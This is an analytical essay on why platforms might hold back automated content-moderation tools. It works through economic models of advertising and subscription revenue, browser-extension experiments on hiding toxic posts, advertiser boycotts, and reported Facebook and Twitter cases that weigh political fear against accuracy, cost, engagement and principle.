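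Before Tool C exists, the best technology available to the invented platform is Tool B, which at a cost ratio of 10 does more harm than no tool at all. Under Hurwitz's test, the firm would still have to run Tool B to keep its legal protection, unless a court agreed that 99,900 wrongful removals a day were too many to be reasonable.

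## Working out what moderation does to revenue, and why a better tool may not pay

Hurwitz's test would require a platform to run the best tool available, but a platform free to choose would also consider whether the tool makes money. Moderation changes who uses a service, how long they stay and what advertisers pay to reach them. The threshold rule gives each error a fixed weight and ignores these effects. Economists who have modelled them find that a platform funded by advertising can earn more with a mediocre tool than with a perfect one. A firm could therefore decide against building a better tool even without considering politics.

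### A model of who joins

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, give every person a position x between 0 (the mildest) and 1 (the most extreme). People are spread evenly along the scale, and they post material as extreme as they are. Posting is worth αx to them, so extreme people enjoy it most. Reading is worth v, less the harm from every post more extreme than the reader's own. Milder posts bother nobody. The platform removes everything above a line, y. For a person below the line, the value of joining is

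U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2,

where the last term adds up the harm from all the posts between x and y. People join if the total is at least zero. A person above the line can read but not post, and also suffers a cost c from being silenced, which leaves v − c. Liu and colleagues assume that c is larger than v, so this person leaves.

If α = 0.2, v = 0.3 and the platform removes nothing, y is 1, and the mildest person gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and stays away. So does everyone below about 0.46, so about 54% of people join. If the platform removes everything above 0.77, the mildest person gets almost exactly zero and joins, along with everyone else up to the line. The platform loses the most extreme 23% but gains the mildest 46%, so about 77% now join. Since advertisers pay per user, revenue rises by 44%. A stricter line would only lose people, because everyone below 0.77 has already joined. Moderation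 stops raising revenue if people care enough about posting, which with this v means an α above 0.77.

A platform that charges a subscription chooses its fee and its moderation line together. With the same numbers, it does best by removing everything above 0.45 and charging 0.2, which 45% of people will pay. It is stricter because a calmer feed lets it charge more. The line that maximises users' total wellbeing is about 0.66, between the two platforms' lines.

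As a rough check, the researchers paid people to read and grade the moderation policies of 103 platforms. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on advertising tended to have looser policies. The pattern fits the model, but written policies are weak evidence of enforcement, and two platforms are too few to support a strong conclusion.

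### Why a leaky tool can earn more from advertising

Now suppose the tool removes only 80% of the posts above the line and wrongly removes 20% of those below it. Let c be 0.35.

With a perfect tool, the most extreme person gets 0.3 from reading but loses 0.35 from having every post removed, so the total is −0.05 and the person leaves. With the leaky tool, a fifth of that person's posts stay up, which adds 0.04, and losing the rest subtracts only 0.28. The total is then 0.3 + 0.04 − 0.28 = 0.06, so the person stays. Everyone more extreme than about 0.72 also stays. This group is 28% of the population, and the perfect tool would have driven out most of them.

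Milder people now have more reason to leave, because they sometimes lose a post and they see some of the extreme ones. To keep the mildest, the platform has to lower its line to 0.67. People between 0.67 and 0.72 leave, since they lose most of their posts and still dislike what the most extreme people write. About 96% of people join, compared with 77% under the perfect tool.

The same formulas give the revenue at other levels of accuracy, if revenue with no tool is 100:

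| Posts above the line removed | Posts below the line removed by mistake | Advertising revenue | Subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 134 | 100 (tool left off) |
| 70% | 30% | 172 | 100 (tool left off) |
| 80% | 20% | 178 | 116 |
| 90% | 10% | 150 | 135 |
| 100% | 0% | 144 | 155 |

Subscription revenue keeps rising with accuracy because the extreme people an inaccurate tool retains are worth little to a platform that charges. The most extreme person gains 0.06 from joining and will not pay a fee of 0.15, so keeping such people adds no subscribers and annoys the ones who pay. As accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, the number of subscribers hardly changes, but the fee they will accept rises by about 30%. An advertising platform has no fee to raise. In an essay for a general audience, Yildirim, Zhang and Liu write that less accurate technology "creates a porous community with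 more eyeballs".

Executives often blame weak technology when critics say they moderate badly. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, once said the error rate was higher than he was happy with. Liu and colleagues reply that the limit on the technology "can be a strategic choice for the platform". If a better tool would shrink the audience, a firm has a reason not to build it, even if building it costs nothing. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022), the revised version of the paper, drops that sentence from its introduction but keeps the result.

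The model also predicts that a firm with an already accurate tool will loosen its rules as the tool improves. In the example, the best line moves from 0.67 with the leaky tool to 0.77 with the perfect one. A firm that relaxes its rules soon after buying better software may therefore appear to be giving in to pressure when it is only maximizing revenue.

### What the result depends on

Much depends on c, how much people mind losing their posts. At c = 0.6, the most extreme person leaves even under the imperfect tool, which then brings in 67% of people against 77% for a perfect one, so better technology pays. The researchers could not solve the imperfect case fully by algebra, so they searched a grid of values for α, v and c. Throughout the grid, an advertising platform did better with an imperfect tool when c was small and with a perfect one when c was large. Nobody has measured c, so we can't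 use the model to work out which case applies to Facebook.

The even spread of people along the scale also matters, because it puts as many users in the most extreme tenth of the scale as in any other tenth. The leaky tool's advantage comes from keeping those extreme users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people with extreme views are probably a minority. If there were fewer of them, the leaky tool would gain less by keeping them, though they would also do less harm to other readers.

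A reader might also object that no platform would deploy a tool that deletes a fifth of its acceptable posts, which is 200 times the rate of Tool A, the worse of the invented tools. But the revenue gain doesn't depend on those deletions. A tool that missed a fifth of the extreme posts and never removed an acceptable one would bring in about 99% of people in the example, even more than the original leaky tool. In the model, then, an advertising platform has an incentive to miss violations but no reason to tolerate wrongful removals, so the common complaint that software deletes harmless posts is not evidence for the model.

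A harder objection is that a firm with a perfect tool could copy the leaky one by ignoring a random fifth of the violations it finds. It would then earn at least as much as before, so the firm can be hurt by a better tool only if it must act on everything it detects. The model includes no reason why it must, but there are some in practice. The EU requires platforms to act on illegal posts they know about. Even where the law doesn't require action, a leaked memo about deliberately leaving up one violation in five would be a scandal, while "our software missed it" is an ordinary excuse. Not knowing is therefore valuable to the firm mainly because of legal and political risk, so if firms do choose weaker tools strategically, the choice probably isn't purely commercial.

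The model leaves out politics. Liu and colleagues say they avoid partisan content and consider posts such as graphic violence and harassment, where people agree about which post is worse and differ only in how much they mind. Partisan posts can't be ranked this way, because each side finds the other's posts extreme. Most Republicans in Appel and colleagues' survey objected to the removal of other people's posts, but no one in the model does. The model also has no regulators, boycotts or pressure from senators. In the example, a backlash would have to cost the platform about 31% of its revenue before the platform earned more with no moderation than with a perfect tool. We would need evidence on real backlashes to know whether they get that large.

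The model also leaves out the cost of moderating. Facebook planned to spend $3.7 billion on safety and security in 2019. A tool that cut that by a tenth would save $370 million a year, which might be reason enough to build it regardless of its effect on the audience.

### When advertisers care what their ads appear beside

Advertisers in that model pay the same for every user. The results still hold if the price falls slightly as the feed gets more extreme, but only slightly. In the example, the leaky tool would lose its advantage if it made advertisers pay 19% less per user.

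Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, focus on advertisers, who are attracted when a platform removes unsafe posts because this protects their brands from embarrassment. Removal also enlarges the audience if users dislike those posts. If users enjoy them, it shrinks the audience, and the platform has to choose between reaching more people and protecting brands.

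The platform removes nothing if the damage to an advertiser's reputation is smaller than the advertising income that the unsafe posts bring in. Past that point, a lot depends on how expensive moderation is. Suppose users have a slight taste for unsafe posts. With the values that Madio and Quinn use in their charts, the platform removes the following share of unsafe content:

| Damage to an advertiser's reputation if everything stays up | Cheap moderation | Moderation at 2.5 times the cost |
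|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 10% |

Each advertiser can earn at most 0.9 from reaching the whole audience, which gives a scale for the first column. When moderation is cheap, frightened advertisers get a cleaner platform. When it is expensive, the platform responds up to a point, then gives up and cuts its advertising prices instead. A cheaper tool therefore makes boycotts more effective, and LLMs are making it cheaper to moderate difficult posts. This works against the result of Liu and colleagues, although in their model the tool becomes more accurate, while in this one it becomes cheaper.

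Madio and Quinn also find that competition for users tends to make platforms more lenient. A tax on advertising revenue does the same by reducing what the platform gains from pleasing advertisers. Their model does not cover partisan disputes either. To do so, it would need separate terms for advertisers who fear being seen beside a conservative post and those who fear being seen to boycott conservatives.

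### Experiments on hiding toxic posts

Both models depend on what users do when a platform removes unpleasant posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this without the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text for six weeks from a randomly chosen group, who were not told when this would start.

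A classifier estimated what share of people would find each post or comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which was about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen. This cut the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%.

| Measure | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 1.3 minutes a day less (9%) |
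| Ads seen on Facebook | 2.3 a day fewer (27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | 0.5 a day fewer (6%) |
| Time on 38 other websites | 1.8 minutes a day more (22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | 30% lower on Facebook, 25% lower on Twitter |

At Facebook's 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, the loss is about 1.5 cents per user per day, or under $6 a year, which is a large sum across billions of users. To make up for 27% fewer ads, Facebook would have to charge 37% more for each remaining ad, while Twitter would need to charge only about 6% more.

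This is good causal evidence because the experiment randomized who saw the toxic posts. It is less clear how far it applies to real moderation decisions. The extension worked only on text in desktop browsers, for people who used them heavily. A score of 0.3 also covers many merely rude posts that no platform bans, so the experiment hid much more than enforcing the rules would. The extra time went largely to other social media such as Reddit. If every platform hid toxic posts, users would have fewer places to go, so each platform might lose less than it would by acting alone.

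A second experiment, with 4,120 online participants, suggests that curiosity leads people to spend longer with posts they call rude. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. They may not have enjoyed it, since there was some sign that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts, though not further profane ones. Platforms that measure success by clicks could therefore show people posts they would pay to avoid.

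Filtering doesn't necessarily make users happier, though. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar extension for six weeks with 664 desktop users, some of them during the 2024 US election. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among users for whom it hid toxic posts. Loneliness may be part of the reason. This result gives a firm little reason to expect that grateful users will offset its lost advertising.

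However, an experiment on Twitter's enforcement suggests that moderation can increase use of a platform. For *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021), Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter, which made the company more likely to remove them. Reporting did not change how much the people who posted them used the platform or how often they posted hate again. But when the hateful tweet was a reply, reporting it raised the time the person attacked spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%, according to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022).

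Both findings can be right. A hateful reply may drive its target away while entertaining onlookers, and the extension mostly hid posts from onlookers. Twitter's rule was also narrower than the extension's. If these differences explain the results, a tool that finds attacks on particular people could pay for itself, while one that removes general nastiness would lose money. A firm might then build the first and hold back the second for commercial reasons alone.

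### What boycotts and looser rules did to revenue

Apart from experiments, the evidence comes from a few episodes in which advertisers left or a platform relaxed its rules. In each, many other things changed at the same time.

| Episode | Revenue afterwards | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: advertisers leave over extremist videos, March 2017 | Advertising revenue of $8.2 billion in 2017 and $11.2 billion in 2018 | Online video was growing fast |
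| Facebook: "Stop Hate for Profit" boycott, July 2020 | Advertising revenue up 22% in July–September on a year earlier | The pandemic moved shopping online |
| X: Elon Musk buys Twitter and loosens moderation, from October 2022 | Advertising revenue down by about half by July 2023, according to Musk | Mass layoffs, Musk's own posts, a weak advertising market |
| Meta: looser rules and less automated enforcement, January 2025 | Total revenue up 22% in 2025, as in 2024 | AI improved the targeting of ads |

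The YouTube boycott began when *The Times* of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos. Large companies including AT&T and Johnson & Johnson suspended their spending. YouTube responded mainly by tightening its rules on which videos could carry ads, rather than by deleting videos. In January 2018 it began requiring channels to have at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year to carry ads. Creators bore much of the cost. Madio and Quinn cite research finding that the tighter policy pushed creators towards Patreon, where fans pay them directly. YouTube's revenue grew by 37% the next year, but it might have grown faster without the boycott, or slower if YouTube had done nothing to win advertisers back.

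In 2020 more than a thousand advertisers, including Unilever and Verizon, joined the advertising boycott of Facebook. Facebook's shares fell by 8% on one day in June and recovered within weeks. At a staff meeting reported by *The Information*, Zuckerberg predicted that "all these advertisers will be back on the platform soon enough". The company had over nine million advertisers, and its hundred largest brought in about 16% of its revenue. If all hundred had left for all of July and nobody had replaced them, Facebook would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue. But Facebook sells ads by auction, so when one bidder leaves, the next highest takes the slot, usually at a slightly lower price.

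Twitter was much more exposed, because its advertising revenue, about $4.5 billion in 2021, came mostly from large brands that wanted to be noticed and could do that elsewhere. GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising, classified Twitter as "high-risk" soon after the takeover. Twitter's average price per thousand ads fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023. Both price and revenue fell after moderation became looser, which fits the idea that advertisers punish lax moderation.

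But looser moderation was only one of several things that may have driven advertisers away. Musk had dismissed much of the ad sales staff. In November 2022, after X began selling verification badges, an impostor posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. A year later Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and companies including IBM, Apple and Disney paused their advertising. Any of these could have cost X money even if it had kept its old moderation rules. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the average ad price was back up to $2.23 in 2024, though X had not restored its former moderation. That doesn't mean revenue recovered, because X may have been selling fewer ads. The researchers know of no causal estimate of how much advertisers care about toxicity, and cite a study finding that many don't know when their ads run beside misinformation.

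Like X, Meta loosened its rules, and its revenue grew at the same rate as before. Meta dropped its fact-checkers only in the United States, which allows a comparison between regions. Advertising revenue from users in North America grew by 18% in both the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while growth in Europe slowed from 22% to 14%. Exchange rates and the economy affect those figures, and one quarter is a short period. Still, if American advertisers had left in large numbers over the change, a drop should have been visible. Small losses could easily go unnoticed, since a fall of one percentage point in Meta's 2025 growth would be worth $1.6 billion and look like normal variation.

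Advertisers had also become warier of boycotting by then. X sued an advertisers' association in August 2024, and the association closed its brand-safety programme within days. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company did not steer clients' spending away from publishers because of their politics. A brand that disliked Meta's new rules had more reason to cut its budget quietly than to announce the cut, so the lack of a public boycott in 2025 is weak evidence that advertisers didn't mind.

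## Judging whether a firm held a tool back because of the controversy

Firms rarely announce why they dropped a moderation tool, and when they do, they may leave out the main reason. Outsiders have to infer it from what the firm did and from what its staff wrote or told reporters. Five explanations cover most cases, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What staff write to one another | When the firm acts | How far the tool gets | What happens to less disputed content |
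|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political fear | Which party, official or campaign will object | Near elections and hearings, or after threats | It works, and then someone measures whom it affects | The same tool runs there |
| Poor accuracy | Error rates and examples of wrongful removals | After test results, and again when the software improves | It fails its tests | The tool runs wherever it makes few mistakes |
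| Cost | Budgets, hardware and staff time | In budget rounds and layoffs | It rarely gets past a prototype | The use that saves the most money comes first |
| Lost engagement | Visits, time spent and advertising income | After an experiment on users | It works, and the firm weakens it until usage recovers | Popular content escapes, whatever its politics |
| Free-speech principle | What users should be free to say, whoever they are | At any time, whoever is in power | Managers reject the idea itself | The tool removes spam, illegal content and little else |

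Evidence counts only to the extent that one explanation predicts it better than the others do. Suppose an outsider thinks poor accuracy is four times as likely as political fear to be the reason a firm held a tool back. A memo warning of a backlash then leaks, and such a memo is, say, six times as likely to come from a firm that fears controversy as from one with an inaccurate tool. The odds move from 4 to 1 against fear to 6 to 4 in its favour. Learning that the firm uses similar software against spam should hardly change these odds. Both explanations predict this, because spam is less controversial than political speech and also easier to detect. It is more useful to compare two uses of one tool that are equally hard for the software but anger different people.

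A company's denial that it held a tool back because of the controversy is weak evidence on its own, since a firm would deny this whether or not it was true. The denial deserves more weight when it comes with a specific reason that someone could check, such as a test result.

Fear of controversy is hardest to distinguish from principle. A manager who objects that a tool would mainly affect conservatives may be afraid of Republican officials, or may sincerely think that enforcement should affect both sides equally. A manager with that principle should object just as firmly when a tool mainly affects the left, or a party abroad that can't hurt the firm.

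### False news on Facebook, 2016 and 2017

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported a former Facebook contractor's claim that colleagues kept conservative stories out of "Trending", the platform's list of popular news topics. Facebook denied it. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, report that an internal review did not substantiate the claims. The company still invited prominent conservatives to meet Mark Zuckerberg, fired the contractors and gave their job to an algorithm. The algorithm soon promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The controversy pushed Facebook towards automation, so fear of controversy does not always lead firms to use fewer automated tools.

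After that November's presidential election, Gizmodo reported that Facebook had shelved an update to its News Feed. According to one anonymous source, the update would have identified hoax stories and shown them to fewer people, and would have affected right-wing sites most. Facebook replied that it "did not build and withhold any News Feed changes" because of their effect on one party. It did not answer Gizmodo's question about whether it had built such an update.

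The evidence that Facebook held the tool back out of political fear is weak. Executives were reviewing Facebook's products that year to remove any appearance of bias, and in June the company released an update that demoted spam, which is less disputed. Both facts fit that explanation. But only one source described the decision to shelve the tool, and Gizmodo acknowledged that the tool might have had other defects. Gizmodo also had a stake in the story, because it had started the Trending dispute.

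The evidence about the following month is stronger. After the election, Facebook staff searched for pages that had spread false news, in an effort they called "Project P", for propaganda. They found dozens, nearly all right-leaning and run from abroad for money. Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation, describes a videoconference that December in which Joel Kaplan, the company's most senior Republican, told colleagues, "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives." When one of them pressed for removing every page, Kaplan replied that conservatives "don't believe it to be fake news" and asked for time to write guidelines that Facebook could defend to its critics. The company quickly removed a few of the worst pages and left most up.

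A senior executive thus based the argument on which party would be affected, which someone worried about accuracy or cost would have little reason to mention. The account comes from anonymous people familiar with the meeting, and Kaplan declined to comment. Facebook told the *Post* that global policy goals guide its decisions, not political calculation. Kaplan's request for guidelines was reasonable, because a firm that deletes pages without a settled rule can't explain why it left others up.

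Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice-president for integrity, points out in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the company launched its fact-checking programme in the same month. That programme upset some Republicans. Fear probably explains why Facebook removed so few pages at once, but the company still acted against false news. Project P also produced a list of pages rather than software, so it is better evidence of how executives weighed partisan effects than of why any tool was held back.

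A year later Facebook adjusted its feed to show less political news. Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that policy executives worried about the effect on the right, including the Daily Wire, a conservative site. Engineers then redesigned the change to affect left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved it. Facebook replied that it had not made changes "with the intent of impacting individual publishers".

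That reply doesn't refute the main claim, since a company can change the balance between left and right without having any one publisher in mind. Cost doesn't explain the redesign, and accuracy explains it only if executives thought the original version judged conservative sites unfairly. The evidence that politics shaped the design is therefore fairly good, although it depends on unnamed insiders.

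The evidence about the damage is much weaker. Clara Jeffery, the magazine's editor, put its loss at $400,000 to $600,000 a year and said Facebook had "specifically targeted" it. Her claims appear in TheWrap's *Mother Jones Editor-in-Chief Says Facebook's Algorithm Change Decimated Site's Traffic* (2020) and in the magazine's own article, which was also an appeal for donations. The *Journal* did not go as far as reporting deliberate targeting. Facebook was also favouring posts from friends and family over news from every publisher around then, so the redesign can account for only part of the loss.

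### Facebook's work on polarisation

In 2017 and 2018, several Facebook teams studied whether the site was driving people apart and what might reduce the harm. Staff told executives in a 2018 presentation that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." An earlier study of large German political groups had found that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through Facebook's recommendations.

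One Facebook team, Common Ground, wanted to help people argue better. If two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines, for example, its moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup. The team also proposed recommending a wider range of groups. In a mid-2018 document, it warned that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". People who heard Kaplan's comments said he called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". The main explanations for holding back this part of the work are therefore lost engagement and an objection on principle.

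Another proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that very active users disproportionately favoured. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more influence over the feed than someone who did so on 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some appeared on the site for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The change would have affected the far right and the far left most.

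People familiar with the debate said that Kaplan raised the case of a Girl Scout troop that would lose its audience because it shared constantly to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but told the *Journal* about a concern for publishers with enthusiastic followings. Both are objections about wrongful demotions, so they belong under accuracy. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its weighting by 80% and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again. If the effect shrank in proportion, a post that would have lost half its audience under the original weighting lost only a tenth.

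Political fear is most visible in the review process, which staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Significant changes to how the feed ranked posts for quality or safety needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments, and disapproval from Kaplan's team could end a project. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that negative reviews from the policy team ended a classifier for "hyperpolarized" content. Researchers had found a larger network of far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even demoting clickbait affected conservatives more. This resembles the example of Party X and Party Y, in which a neutral rule removes more posts from one side.

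Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the reviews, defended them as a check on engineers who might let their own politics influence the platform. That principle of even treatment should apply in every country. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team proposed Sparing Sharing, said that such changes affected conservatives more in the United States and had the opposite effect elsewhere, but that executives focused narrowly on American politics. Uribe had lost the argument and left the company, so he is not a neutral source. If his account is accurate, it suggests that the firm acted more from fear of controversy than from principle.

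In reply, Rosen accused the *Journal* of using "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" to suggest that Facebook did not care. Rosen listed changes that Facebook had made, sometimes at the expense of revenue, such as demoting clickbait and restricting which groups it recommended. Some of this is consistent with the *Journal*'s report that many projects survived in a weaker form. But Rosen neither denied that Facebook had dropped other projects nor explained why. There is strong evidence that Facebook held tools back in this period, and reasonably good evidence that political fear was one reason. The *Journal*'s account does not establish that it was the main reason, since executives also cited engagement, mistakes and principle.

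### Tools that Facebook limited in 2020

A 2020 case allows a comparison between similar uses of one tool. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, *New York Times*, 2020) reports that Facebook notified people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and that employees proposed extending the notices to other false news under the name "correct the record". According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed the extension because it would send more notices to people who shared false stories from right-wing sites.

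Facebook had already built the tool and was using it, so neither cost nor principle explains much of the decision not to extend it. Rosen disputed the account and said the tool had not worked as well as hoped. That reason is specific, but Facebook published no figures to support it and kept using the tool for Covid. The emergency might have justified using a mediocre tool that wasn't worth extending to other topics. Even so, this is some of the better evidence of political fear in the Facebook record, because the software and the type of notice were the same and the main difference was the topic.

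The "hate bait" detector is a more ambiguous case. It found posts that broke no rule but attracted many hateful comments, so that Facebook could show them to fewer people. Facebook used it on groups but not on pages, which organisations and public figures run. Two people said the policy team made that choice after working out that right-wing publishers would lose most. Rosen said a publisher should not suffer for its followers' comments, and that attackers could reduce a page's reach by flooding it with abuse. Strangers can usually comment more easily on a page than in a group, so the risk of such attacks explains Facebook's choice about as well as politics does.

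A written record links lost engagement to Facebook's decision to weaken one moderation tool. Facebook trained software to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that users opened Facebook less often. The team then applied a weaker demotion to more posts, usage held up, and Facebook approved that version. A spokesman said that the company never changed the feed solely because of time spent, which does not rule out time spent as one of the reasons.

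Political fear did not always prevail, either. Days after the November 2020 election, as President Trump called the vote rigged, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. CNN and NPR became more visible, while the right-wing Breitbart and the left-wing Occupy Democrats became less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Rosen said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary. The timing of the change suggests that Facebook was not concerned only with avoiding conservative anger.

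### Findings on race and hate speech

From mid-2019 Facebook let software delete hate speech without a human check. Its rules treated all racial groups alike, so contempt for white people counted as hate speech just as contempt for Black people did. Researchers found that the results did not match what users thought most harmful. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, in an April 2020 document, staff said about 90% of removable "hate speech" expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, though the period covered is unclear. Of the content that users reported as most harmful, 55% attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

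Part of the cause was technical. Phrases like "men are pigs" were common, and the software found them more readily than rarer and nastier posts. Facebook also stopped automatically deleting many slurs, because the software couldn't tell when members of a group were using them affectionately with each other.

In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts. Of the ten rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. White conservatives in Southern states gave similar answers. In December the team proposed that software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report other attacks for human review.

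Kaplan and other leaders rejected the most substantive changes in February 2020. In a document prepared for Kaplan, a policy executive raised the possible reaction of "conservative partners", some of whom might regard hate towards trans people as opinion. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Kaplan had objected to losing automated removals of content such as statements that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The first example agrees with the *Post*'s description of the proposal, but the second is hard to reconcile with it, since people of mixed race were among the five groups.

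The leaders did let the software stop automatically deleting contempt for white people, men and Americans. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reports that this meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Engineers announced the change internally in October 2020, after the protests over George Floyd's killing, an advertising boycott and a harsh civil rights audit. Conservatives were unlikely to welcome it, so fear of them can't fully explain the leaders' decisions. The timing suggests that Facebook was also responding to employees, advertisers and civil rights groups. The document prepared for Kaplan is good evidence that executives considered the political reaction, but a fair-minded manager could share Stone's objection.

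The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* describes research on a 2019 system for disabling Instagram accounts. Three current and former employees told NBC News that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed to be white. The employees said managers told them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues. The gap alone does not prove that the software made more mistakes about Black users, but the company needed more research to find out whether it did.

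Alex Schultz, a Facebook vice-president, denied that the company had ignored research and said it had set extra standards for analysing bias rigorously and ethically. His answer partly confirms that Facebook restricted the work, and the employees' accounts are consistent with one another. It is unclear whether managers were protecting the company's reputation or doubted the method, which relied on guessing each user's race.

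Dwoskin and colleagues describe Project Vibe, an internal study that Facebook finished in early 2018. Executives worried that Black users, who were among the most active on the site, would move to a rival because they thought the hate speech rules were unfair. The risk of losing their engagement would have pushed Facebook towards fixing the problem. But Mark Luckie, a former manager who took part, said the results looked so bad that the company did not want the study to circulate. Facebook said it later acted on many of the study's proposals and investigated wrongful removals.

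Inaccurate software probably explains more of the hate speech left up than these disputes suggest. By late 2020 Facebook was saying that software found about 95% of the hate speech the company identified. Yet internal researchers estimated that Facebook removed less than 5% of all hate speech on the site, according to documents described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The figures are compatible because the first covers only hate speech that Facebook identified. If users post 1,000 hateful comments and Facebook removes 45, of which software found 43 first, the company can truthfully report 96% while leaving 955 comments up. A gap that large is hard to attribute only to concern about conservatives' reactions, and weak software with a cautious removal threshold would also produce it.

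### White supremacists and the Islamic State on Twitter

At a Twitter staff meeting on March 22, 2019, an employee asked why the company had removed Islamic State propaganda but not white supremacist posts. A technical employee explained that aggressive filters also catch innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and that society accepts this in order to remove the Islamic State. In separate discussions, the same employee said that a similar filter for white supremacy could catch Republican politicians, which society would not accept. Vice's *Why Won't Twitter Treat White Supremacy Like ISIS?* found no sign that this was official policy, and Twitter called it inaccurate "on any level".

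The employee's reasoning follows from the threshold formula. If wrongly suspending a senator harms Twitter far more than wrongly suspending an Arabic broadcaster, the company should require much greater certainty before it risks suspending a senator. The same software, with the same errors, would then suspend many suspected jihadists and few suspected white supremacists. An allowlist could have exempted politicians, but not all of their supporters. J.M. Berger, who studies extremism, told Vice that a very large number of white nationalists call themselves avid Trump supporters.

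Accuracy may also explain the difference. Berger noted that Islamic State supporters were few, used the same branding obsessively and formed tight networks, while white nationalists had looser networks and inconsistent branding. Software trained to recognise symbols and connections would do better at identifying Islamic State supporters. Twitter said that automated tools produced 91% of its terrorism suspensions over six months in 2018, and that violations more dependent on context also needed human review.

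The two kinds of propaganda therefore differ in how hard they are to filter as well as in politics, so comparing them can't show which explains why Twitter treated them differently. Error rates for the same filter on both kinds of posts would help, but Twitter published none, and nothing in Vice's account suggests that the company had built and shelved such a filter. The difference in treatment is well established, but one employee's remarks, which the company denied, are weak evidence of the reason for it.

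### The end of Perspective

Google is closing Perspective, a working moderation tool that publishers and platforms use to score how toxic a comment is. *Perspective API*, a notice from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the tool, gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It is not offering users direct help with moving to a replacement.

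Obsolescence is a plausible reason for Google to close its tool for rating people's speech, since a platform can now ask a general LLM to judge a comment under the platform's own rules. Political fear could also explain the closure, but no leaked message or public threat connects it to politics. Unless such evidence appears, obsolescence is the better explanation.

### A forecast that AI censorship would spread

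Forecasts can show what people expected firms to do before the controversy changed. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He imagined far more AI propaganda and AI-enabled censorship from 2024 onwards, with liberals and conservatives eventually using separate technology. In one passage, quoted in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), engineers train a news feed to reduce the chance that a user will post something "worthy of censorship in the next 48 hours".

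Many of the technical predictions did well in the evaluation, and they were generally judged more accurate than those about society. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said of the propaganda and censorship story, "I think I basically missed this." He recalled that in 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and used moderation to influence debate. The forecast assumed that they would continue with better software. He suggested that perhaps "it became uncool for tech companies to do that", so they did less of it, and some switched to supporting Trump.

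If companies had been slow to adopt AI, the forecast could have failed without any change in their attitude to moderation. Kokotajlo had usually explained the miss this way but came to doubt it in the interview. The essay had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the real number passed a billion, so slow adoption in general can't explain the miss.

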